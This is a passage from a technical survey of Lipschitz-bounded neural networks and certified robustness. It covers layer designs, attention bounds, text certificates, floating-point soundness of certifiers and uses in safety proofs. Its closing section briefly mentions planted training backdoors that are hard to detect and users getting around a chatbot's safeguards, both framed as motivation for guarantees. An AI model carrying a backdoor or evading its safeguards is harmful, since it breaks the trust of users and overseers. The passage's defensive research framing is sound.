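ReLU also works if the layer has a residual connection, since x − 2 relu(x) = −|x|. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate every scalar function with the same constant on a closed, bounded domain. The question is open for functions with several outputs, as in most classifiers.

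### Layers derived from the semidefinite condition

That residual layer is the simplest case of the SLL layer, whose general form is

x − 2θD⁻¹ relu(θᵀx + b)

where D is a diagonal matrix containing the sum of absolute values in each row of θᵀθ. Suppose the input changes by d. Let u = θᵀd be the change in the inputs to the ReLUs and v the change in their outputs. The squared change in the layer's output is

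‖d‖² − 4vᵀD⁻¹u + 4‖θD⁻¹v‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 4vᵀD⁻¹(u − v) ≤ ‖d‖²

The first step holds because D − θᵀθ has no negative eigenvalue. The second applies LipSDP's inequality v(u − v) ≥ 0 to each unit, with the entries of D⁻¹ as multipliers. The layer therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for every θ, and it can be trained without a semidefinite solver. The Sandwich layer goes further by placing an activation between two matrices derived from one orthogonal matrix.

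One can also add LipSDP's matrix condition to the training problem, but the condition contains products of weights and multipliers, which make the problem non-convex. Yin and Lesage-Landry obtain a convex problem for one hidden layer by fixing the multipliers, the output weights and the activation patterns on the training data. Solving this problem can improve an already trained network, but the method does not scale as well as the layers above.

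### Why the maximum norm is harder

Nearly all these networks certify Euclidean distances. In the maximum norm, the only linear maps that preserve every length reorder the entries and flip signs, so they cannot combine features. For example, a row with weights (0.5, 0.5) has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in this norm, and it passes on the change (1, 1) in full but removes (1, −1). Every layer that mixes features therefore shrinks some changes, and the losses accumulate with depth. Leino and colleagues found the product bound loose in this norm, where other certification methods have worked better.

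Converting a Euclidean certificate into a limit on the change to each colour value gives a very weak guarantee. A radius of 36/255 lets one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image change by 36 of its 255 steps if the others stay the same. If all 3,072 values change equally, each can change by only 0.65 of a step, and the smallest possible change in a digital image is one step.

### Verified robust accuracy in 2026

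The highest figures come from LipNeXt, published in January 2026. The table compares it with BRONet (2025) and LiResNet, two earlier networks with small Lipschitz constants. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset and Euclidean radius | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Plain accuracy | Verified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
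| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | No | 18.8% | 14.2% |
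| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 41.0% | 22.4% |

On ImageNet at the small radius, LipNeXt beats BRONet trained with generated images by only half a percentage point, and it has 23 times as many parameters. Its lead is clearer at a radius of 1. Ordinary classifiers have passed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet, usually after training on far more data, but their global bounds certify practically nothing.

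Randomized smoothing can use any existing network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and predicts the most frequent class. If the top two classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under this noise, the certified radius is

(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. This too is a global Lipschitz guarantee, as *Lipschitz Thinking* points out, because Ψ⁻¹ of each probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the original network.

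Smoothing has to estimate the probabilities from samples, so a certificate can be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%. Sampling is also slow. Leino and colleagues needed over ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set by smoothing, but only 0.4 seconds with GloRo.

Smoothing appears to do better at larger radii. Leino and colleagues list a 2019 smoothing variant that reaches 63% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt's best result at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42, is 55.8%. The comparison is rough because the networks and training data differ. For ImageNet, *LipNeXt* adopts the radius of 1 from work on smoothing but reports no smoothing results for comparison.

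### Does the constraint itself cost accuracy?

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that constraining a network's Lipschitz constant does not limit how it can classify inputs. Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a function with a constant of 1 and the same predictions. They also trained a constrained network to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy, so the constraint does not stop a network from learning very complicated boundaries.

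One explanation for much of the lost accuracy is the loss function. An ordinary network can reduce cross-entropy by making its scores ever larger, but the Lipschitz constraint prevents this. In a two-class problem, an input correctly classified with a score of 0.3 gets a probability of only 57%, so training continues to favor a wider margin for it, even if that worsens results on harder inputs. Multiplying the scores by a "temperature" of 20 inside the loss raises the probability to 99.8%, so training can focus on inputs the network still misclassifies. With tuned settings, a small constrained network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

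But the same settings reduce the certified radii. Béthune and colleagues found a trade-off between plain and robust accuracy whichever loss they used. Rescaling does not avoid it, because dividing the scores by L also divides the margins by L. In LipNeXt's ImageNet experiments, training the two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 lowered its plain accuracy from 57% to 41%. Both versions have the same Lipschitz constraint, so the lower accuracy comes from training for larger margins.

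### The law of robustness

Larger margins may also require larger networks. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider functions with p parameters that fit n noisy examples with d input dimensions. If σ² is the variance of the label noise and the mean squared training error is below σ² by at least γ, then, up to logarithmic factors, the Lipschitz constant is very likely at least of the order of

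(γ/σ) · √(nd/p)

Fitting n data points in d dimensions generically takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays fixed as n and d grow takes about nd parameters.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that the values of any Lipschitz function on random inputs cluster tightly around their average. For a function with constant L, at least one of the labels −1 and 1 therefore has probability at most about e^(−d/L²) at a random input. With random labels, the probability that a given function fits all n examples is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so probably none of them fits unless p is at least about nd/L².

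The law gives a necessary network size, which may not be sufficient. It also applies only to networks that fit part of the noise, so stopping training earlier can avoid it. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the isoperimetry assumption and get a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for neural networks on any bounded data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work extends the law to common classification losses, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs.

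Bubeck and Sellke use the law to estimate that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they say the estimate is speculative. They count 14 million images and assume that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values. The usual training set has only about 1.2 million images, which lowers the estimate to a few billion parameters, close to LipNeXt's size. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which, with the smaller training set, would lower the parameter estimate to about 50 million. We therefore cannot use the law to determine whether LipNeXt is too small.

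Larger networks can have higher verified robust accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised verified robust accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised plain accuracy but lowered verified robust accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which the authors attribute to overfitting. More data helps, but with diminishing returns. *Lipschitz Thinking* cites a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to verified robust accuracy.

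## Do transformers have a global Lipschitz constant?

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain self-attention layers. A standard self-attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A whole transformer can still have a finite constant because most designs normalize the input to each attention layer, but the known bounds on that constant are too large to certify a useful radius.

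### Why attention can be arbitrarily steep

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. A self-attention layer receives n such vectors, x₁, …, xₙ, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all of them, multiplied by a learned matrix V. The weight of token j in token i's average is proportional to exp(xᵢᵀAxⱼ), where A is another learned matrix, and a softmax makes the weights in each average add up to 1. Transformers run several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel and alternate them with small feed-forward networks.

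Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove that this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant in any p-norm. Two tokens with one entry each are enough to show why. Let A = V = 1, and let the tokens be 0 and t. The first token gives equal weight to both, so its output is t/2. If it moves slightly away from 0, its weights shift at a rate proportional to t, and shifting weight between two tokens that are t apart moves the output by another factor of t. The derivative is

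1/2 + t²/4

which is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. For t = 10, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 raises its output from 5 to 7.32.

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant because the dot product of two tokens changes with one token at a rate equal to the norm of the other, which can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues show that adding biases does not fix this. The softmax is not the cause, since Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2.

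### Bounded inputs

If no token is longer than R, the constant is finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that for one head and the Euclidean norm over all tokens together, it is at most

√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

This grows like R²√n. The √n arises because many tokens can put most of their attention weight on the same token. If 100 tokens do this, moving the shared token by r moves 100 outputs by about r each, a Euclidean change of about 10r.

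Castin and colleagues also prove that if V is the identity, the Lipschitz constant is at least ½√(n − 1) for all n up to 1 + e^(2cR²), where c depends on the eigenvalues of A. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, cR² is between about 100 and 1,000, so this lower bound holds for texts of any realistic length. The upper and lower bounds therefore both grow as √n, but this lower bound lacks the factor R².

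A small example shows that growth with R and growth with n can occur together. Let A and V be the identity. Place one token at R(1, 1)/√2, another at R(1, −1)/√2 and all the others at (0.6R, 0). If R is large, the others divide their attention weight equally between the first two. Moving the first token slightly to the right increases the weight that all the others give it, and the output changes at a rate of about 0.21R²√(n − 2). The upper bound is about 3.5R²√n, so it is at most about 16 times too high here.

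For extremely long sequences, a different upper bound applies that does not depend on n but grows exponentially with R². Castin and colleagues show that a lower bound also grows exponentially with R², although with a different constant in the exponent.

They also measured the slope of attention layers on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The slope typically grew like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, which is slower than in the worst case. The exception was the trained GPT-2, where growth could exceed √n, apparently because the size of its token vectors also changed with the length of the passage. On inputs built to make the slope large, it grew like √n, but those inputs are sequences of vectors that may not correspond to any text.

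### Normalization layers

Transformers usually bound the inputs to attention with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries, divides by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is their variance and ε is a small constant, and then applies a learned scale and shift. With 768 entries per token, as in BERT, a scale of 1 and no shift, the Euclidean norm of the result is at most √768, or about 27.7.

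But normalization itself can have a large Lipschitz constant, because it magnifies the small differences between a token's entries when they are nearly equal. With a scale of 1, its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, or 316 for the common setting ε = 10⁻⁵. For the maximum norm, Kim and colleagues derive a bound that they call loose, which comes to about 243,000. If ε is zero, normalization has no finite Lipschitz constant.

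The same condition applies to RMSNorm, a simpler version that rescales each token to a fixed length. Castin and colleagues suggest bounding RMSNorm followed by attention with their result for R = 1, but that result covers only the attention part. Without an ε, RMSNorm maps two tiny tokens on opposite sides of zero to opposite points on a sphere, however close together they were.

A transformer that normalizes every attention input with a positive ε therefore has a finite global Lipschitz constant for each sequence length, provided its other layers have one too. For 100 token vectors of length up to 27.7, with A and V equal to the identity, the attention bound is about 26,600. Multiplying by 316 gives 8.4 million per layer, so the bound for twelve such layers is about 10⁸³, not counting the feed-forward networks.

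### Attention based on distances

Kim and colleagues propose replacing the dot product with a distance, so that the attention weight is proportional to exp(−‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖²), up to a scaling factor. A distant token then gets almost no weight and has little effect on the output. For the tokens 0 and t with W = 1, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is about 1 at t = 10 and never exceeds 1.31. Both tokens must use the same matrix W, because with two different matrices the Lipschitz constant can be infinite again. For n tokens, the proved bound grows like log n in the maximum norm and like √n · log n in the Euclidean norm, however large the token values are.

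They tested this on predicting the next character of English text, with a fixed learning rate. Two-layer models had a test loss of 1.06 with ordinary attention, 1.17 with distance-based attention and 1.25 when each distance-based attention layer was also divided by its bound. Adding layers removed most of the difference, and the best losses were 1.017, 1.008 and 1.029, in the same order. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond ten layers, while the other two trained stably with 18. The experiment constrained only the attention layers, so it gives no certificate for the whole model.

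LipsFormer, a later design, replaces every part that lacks a finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* lists LipsFormer's substitutes, which include cosine similarity in place of the dot product and a normalization that centres each token without dividing by its spread.

### Training a transformer under an enforced bound

LipsFormer does not limit the weight matrices during training, so its bound can grow. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) limits the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. It also removes layer normalization, divides the attention scores by a larger number than usual, and replaces each residual connection x + φ(x) with a weighted average of x and φ(x). If φ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the average, whereas the ordinary sum can double the bound at every layer.

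A model with about 2 million parameters, trained this way on Shakespeare, had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted 60% of tokens correctly. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), although the baseline may not have been well tuned. The next table gives results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy on the next token |
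|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% |

Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required four times as much training data and a Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴. With that bound, when the top score exceeds the second by 100, the certified radius is below 10⁻²⁶¹. A number that small is lost to rounding when a computer adds it to an embedding of ordinary size.

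Even the bound of 10 certifies very little. It uses the root mean square (RMS) of a vector, which is the square root of the average squared entry. The model has a score for each of roughly 50,000 possible tokens, so a large change in just two scores has a small RMS. The difference between two scores can therefore change by up to 316 times the RMS change of the whole score vector. If the top score leads the next by 10, the certified radius is only about 0.003. The embeddings have an RMS of at most 1, and two perpendicular embeddings of that size are 1.41 apart, about 450 times the radius. Bounding each pair of scores separately could certify a larger radius, but the model has already lost almost half its accuracy.

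The true constants are probably far lower than 10²⁶⁴. Newhouse and colleagues point out that no activation in that model exceeded 160 on a large batch of text, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. This shows that the model stays far from the worst case the bound allows, but small activations do not rule out steep slopes.

*Lipschitz Thinking* reports no known transformer, as of October 2026, certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and it describes Lipschitz-constrained transformers as better suited to stabilizing training. *LipNeXt* leaves attention out of its image classifiers because attention is hard to bound. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies theoretically what Lipschitz continuous transformers can represent.

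### What distance means for text

Even if a transformer had a small Lipschitz constant, a certified radius might not cover any change to the text. The bounds above treat the transformer as a function of its embeddings, which can change by any amount, whereas text changes by whole tokens. Replacing one token with another moves the input by the distance between their embeddings, so a radius smaller than the shortest such distance covers no substitutions. Insertions and deletions are harder to certify because they change the number of vectors, and the usual norms cannot compare sequences of different lengths.

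A more natural measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, bound the Lipschitz constant of convolutional text classifiers in this distance. Inside the network they use a version of it for sequences of vectors, in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. The bound is again a product:

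1. One edit to the text costs at most the length of the longest character embedding or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater.
2. A convolutional layer multiplies the cost by at most the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each position in the kernel.
3. The last layer multiplies it by at most the length of the difference between two classes' weight vectors.

Dividing the margin by the product and rounding down gives a certified number of edits. With a bound of 1 per edit, a margin of 2.7 certifies two edits.

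The LipsLev method trains networks to have a Lipschitz bound of 1. The table shows its results for networks with one convolutional layer. For each dataset, it uses the norm that gave the highest verified accuracy at one edit. The third column comes from running the network on every text one edit away from the input.

| Dataset | Plain accuracy | Robust to one edit, exhaustive check | Verified by LipsLev, one edit | Verified by LipsLev, two edits |
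|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |

For AG-News, LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text and the exhaustive check 29 seconds. Two edits allow too many variants to check exhaustively.

The certificates are weak except on Fake-News. On SST-2, a classifier that always predicts the more common label has a verified accuracy of 55.7%, because its prediction never changes. This is three times the verified accuracy of LipsLev. The constraint also lowers accuracy. The same kind of network reached 86% to 89% on SST-2 validation data with ordinary training, but only 63% to 67% with a bound of 1.

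Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that their method doesn't extend to transformers because attention lacks a Lipschitz constant and nobody has a Lipschitz bound for the tokenizer that most transformers use to group characters before the network receives them. Transformers that work directly on characters avoid the tokenizer but do poorly on some classification tasks.

### Certificates for replaced words

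Other methods certify robustness against an attacker who replaces words, usually with synonyms. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how much a model's outputs can vary with its inputs, which is close to a Lipschitz bound. It also includes a state space model, an alternative to the transformer. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) also bounds the second derivatives, so a linear and a quadratic term together limit the effect of a replacement.

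Randomized smoothing does not require a Lipschitz bound on the network. The proof in *CluCERT* (2025) is for a classifier that predicts from a random selection of a text's words. Suppose it keeps 10 words out of 100 and an attacker replaces three of the 100. There is a 72.7% chance that it keeps none of the replaced words, in which case the prediction cannot change. The probability of any class therefore changes by at most 27.3 percentage points, and the most likely class stays the same if it leads by more than 54.7 points.

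As with Gaussian noise, this amounts to a Lipschitz bound, but with distance measured in replaced words. Each replacement changes a class's probability by at most 10 percentage points. The underlying model can be a transformer, but the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which has to predict from a tenth of the words.

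## Does a certificate hold for the program that actually runs?

The proofs behind Lipschitz certificates use exact real arithmetic, but computers round. The 32-bit floating-point format (float32) that most networks use keeps about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 from that gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. So the result of a sum depends on the precision and on the order of the additions.

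Rounding can affect a certificate in three places:

- **The Lipschitz bound.** The program that computes it may return a number below the true constant.
- **The margin.** The certifier compares a rounded margin with a rounded limit.
- **The network's output.** At the certified input and at every input nearby, the scores differ slightly from those in the theorem.

### Norm estimates that are too low

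Stopping power iteration early can produce a false certificate, because its estimates approach the spectral norm from below. For example, a classifier with two inputs and the scores 2x1 and x2 has a weight matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. If power iteration starts from (0.001, 1), the first two estimates are both 1.0000 to four decimal places. A program that stops once the estimate changes by less than 0.1% would return half the true norm.

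At the input (1, 0), the margin is 2. With a Lipschitz bound of 1, the usual rule gives a certified radius of 2/√2, or 1.41. That certificate is false because the two scores are equal at (0.2, 0.4), which is 0.89 away. The correct Lipschitz constant gives a radius of 0.71.

An error term based on the last vector cannot fix this. If the iteration starts from exactly (0, 1), it returns the same vector in every round and the estimate is always 1. The calculation is exact, but it only shows that 1 is a singular value of the matrix, not that it is the largest. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, give such starting vectors as one reason to avoid power iteration. A random start is very unlikely to be this bad, but a proof has to cover every possible start.

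Gram iteration, the method of Delattre and colleagues, approaches the norm from above. For this matrix, its successive bounds are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Rounding can make these bounds too low as well. After one squaring, the diagonal entries are 4 and 1. Suppose the program divides them by 4.13 to keep the numbers small and drops every digit after the first decimal place, which leaves 0.9 and 0.2. Taking the Frobenius norm and undoing the division and the squaring gives 1.95, which is below the true norm of 2.

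Adding the Frobenius norm of what the rounding removed, before undoing the division, makes the bound valid again, because the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The corrected bound is 2.03. Tobler and colleagues do this calculation in exact fractions. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* adds a term for rounding errors in the matrix multiplication itself, so that the multiplication can run in fast 64-bit arithmetic.

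### Checking a semidefinite solver's answer

LipSDP's bound √ρ is valid if no multiplier is negative and the matrix M has no positive eigenvalue. Solvers enforce these conditions only up to a small tolerance. For the example network relu(2x1 − 1) − relu(−2x1 − 1) + 2 relu(x2), the smallest valid ρ is 20. If a solver returns ρ = 19.99 with the optimal multipliers 2.5, 2.5 and 20, M has a positive eigenvalue of about 0.0013, and √ρ is about 4.4710. A LipSDP bound must hold for any biases, but changing the first two from −1 to 1 gives a network whose true Lipschitz constant is √20, or about 4.4721, which is above the returned bound.

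The safe approach is to use the solver's answer as a starting point, set any negative multipliers to zero, raise ρ by a small margin and check M again. At ρ = 20 exactly, the largest eigenvalue of M is zero, and a rounded calculation could not reliably determine its sign. At ρ = 20.01, the largest eigenvalue is about −0.0013. By Weyl's inequality, an error matrix E moves the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix by at most the spectral norm of E. Rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic are far smaller than 0.0013 for a five-row matrix, so the check still succeeds after a proved limit on those errors is added to the computed eigenvalue. The certified bound rises to 4.4733, 0.03% above the optimum.

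Raising ρ changes only the rows of M for the network's inputs. If the violation is in the rows for the hidden units, the multipliers have to change too.

Alternatively, one can keep the solver's ρ and add EP-LipSDP's correction, which is the positive eigenvalue times the limit B on the squared changes of all inputs and hidden units. In the example B is 9, so ρ rises to 20.002 and the bound to 4.4723. B can be very large for deep networks, and if it is 10¹⁰, an eigenvalue of just 10⁻⁸ adds 100 to ρ.

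ECLipsE is less exposed to solver errors because it uses the solver only to choose multipliers. The formulas it applies afterward still need to be checked for rounding errors.

### A certifier with a verified program

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the published code for GloRo networks:

- To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector during power iteration. For layers with very small weights, this makes the norm estimate too low.
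- If all scores are equal, the code certifies the prediction at every radius, although the input lies on a decision boundary.
- For extremely small weights, rounding produces a Lipschitz bound of zero.

To test the first flaw, they rescaled an ordinary MNIST network so that one layer had very small weights, which left the network's function practically unchanged. The GloRo code reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified test images. On three networks trained in the intended way, the code's verified robust accuracy exceeded a sound certifier's by at most 0.22 percentage points.

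Tobler and colleagues wrote that sound certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a formal specification. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, then every input that produces this output keeps its class within distance ε. The proof covers the computation of the norms as well as the final comparison. It takes a few standard facts as axioms, such as that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm. It applies to fully connected ReLU networks without biases and assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic.

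Exact fractions make it slow to compute the norms, which took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds. Verified robust accuracy was 95.4% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, but only 36.0% on CIFAR-10 at 0.141. The CIFAR-10 figure is low mainly because the network's accuracy was only 57.7% even on unperturbed images.

### The same network on different machines

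The order of additions in a deployed network can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network in real arithmetic, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the deployed program can produce.

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. Szász and colleagues prove that the resulting interval always contains the exact result of a sum. It also contains the rounded result if the deployed program adds in the same order as the verifier. If the program adds in a different order, its result can fall outside the interval.

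One study tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 MNIST images: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. It used four networks built to misbehave only in certain computing environments. One network was sensitive to precision, and the other three were sensitive to the order of operations. All ten configurations missed the problem in the precision-sensitive network and in the hardest of the other three. All ten detected it in the easiest of the three, and four detected it in the remaining one.

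One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time. The hardest network worked correctly in all eight environments tested, although other valid orders of addition would make it fail.

None of these verifiers relies on a global Lipschitz bound, but the objection applies to any certificate that assumes real arithmetic. Because the networks were designed to be malicious, the results don't show how often guarantees fail for ordinary networks.

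### Adding the network's rounding errors to the certificate

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* searched ordinary networks for false Lipschitz certificates from the Dafny program. It found them on all three of its image networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in float32. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, attacks on every certified test image found no false certificate.

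The result changes if an attacker chooses the weights to magnify rounding errors. At the usual radii, attacks then refuted 24 of the 9,549 certificates for MNIST test images and 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10. These networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and their Lipschitz bounds did not change. A larger Lipschitz bound can't solve the problem, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are.

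The paper's own certifier keeps the Lipschitz bound for the exact network and adds two error terms. Let m be the computed lead of the predicted class over another class at input x, and let L bound how fast the exact lead can change. Let E₀ limit the rounding error in the lead at x, and let E₁ limit it at every input within ε. The certifier requires, for every other class,

m − E₀ − Lε − E₁ > 0

If the computed lead at x is m and its rounding error is at most E₀, the exact lead is at least m − E₀. Moving to an input within distance ε of x lowers the exact lead by at most Lε, and rounding at that new input lowers the computed lead by at most another E₁. The computed lead therefore stays positive if m > E₀ + Lε + E₁.

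The program computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by slightly more than its spectral norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of its inputs, the number of terms in each sum and the format's relative rounding error (2⁻²⁴ for float32). The program must also prove that no number becomes too large for the format. In 16-bit arithmetic, where the relative error is 2⁻¹¹, the bounds are too large for the program to certify anything.

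Before deployment, one can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how far the 32-bit values deviate. This replaces some of the worst-case limits with measurements and recovers part of the lost accuracy.

| Network and Euclidean radius | Plain accuracy | Verified robust accuracy, real arithmetic | Float32, worst-case limits | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
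| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| EMNIST, handwritten characters in 62 classes, 0.3 | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| HIGGS, particle physics data, 0.1 | 71.9% | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 comes from the length of the inputs relative to the radius. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the allowance Lε grows with the radius. The starting limit on the input's length is 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST, so rounding takes up a larger part of the margin on CIFAR-10. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

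The norms for the CIFAR-10 network now take 19.5 seconds to compute instead of many hours, and they almost exactly match the norms computed with exact fractions. Each certificate takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, while GPUPoly, an existing verifier that also accounts for rounding, took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a GPU. GPUPoly's verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 3.0% once it counted most of the float32 rounding. GPUPoly had the easier task in this comparison, because it had to certify only a smaller set of changes around each image and did not count all the rounding.

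### What the machine-checked proofs leave out

The proof checker Rocq verified the theory behind the floating-point certifier, including the new version of Gram iteration, assuming ten standard properties of the spectral norm. The certifier is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines. Its real-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny program's outputs exactly on the three image networks, which is good evidence, but not proof, that this part is correct. Generative AI helped write both the Rocq proof and the Python program.

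The error limits hold for any order of additions, which addresses one of the problems that Szász and colleagues raised. The Rocq proof, however, assumes one fixed order. Some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero, as TensorFlow does in float32. An appendix extends the theory to this case, but that extension has no machine-checked proof. The theory does not yet cover operations that hardware fuses into one step, or special low-precision chips.

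Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle to check two lemmas for TwoSafe, that the encoding of nearby pairs is exact and that splitting it loses no pair. They proved by hand that the final test detects every violation and that the whole algorithm is sound. The tool is an unverified Julia program that uses the commercial solver Gurobi to decide whether a violation is possible. It prevents false alarms by running the network on suspected violations, but it has no similar check for real violations hidden by a solver error. Its theorem also applies to the network in real arithmetic, while the particle classifier is designed for programmable chips, whose arithmetic can differ.

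## What do these guarantees contribute to AI safety?

A global certificate covers inputs that nobody has tested, including those an attacker will choose later. It is most useful when the network is part of a larger system and engineers can describe the rest of that system with equations. It is much less useful for a chatbot, because a limit on how fast outputs change as the input changes does not define which outputs are harmful.

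### What testing cannot establish

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. The paper's example is ChatGPT. Evaluators examined it for months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Test results can also go out of date. A self-driving car might drive a million miles safely and then have more accidents because human drivers become more aggressive around it.

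A backdoor is a trigger, planted during training, that changes a network's behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that one can be cryptographically hard to detect. A global Lipschitz bound limits a backdoor's effect even if nobody has found it. If the bound is 2, a trigger that changes the input by a Euclidean distance of 0.5 cannot flip any prediction with a margin above √2 · 2 · 0.5, or about 1.41. The margin needed rises with the size of the trigger, so the bound gives little protection against a large sticker on a road sign.

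### How a Lipschitz bound enters a stability proof

A neural controller measures the state of a system and chooses an action, which affects the next state. Fukuda and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic conditions should not lead to drastically different actions.

Suppose a system has one state variable x, and its next state is 0.5x + f(x), where f is a network with Lipschitz bound L. If the states of two runs differ by d, the first term halves the difference and the network adds at most L|d|, so the new difference is at most (0.5 + L)|d|. With L = 0.3, the difference shrinks by at least 20% per step and is below 1% of its original size after 21 steps. The bound has to be global for this to hold wherever the two runs start.

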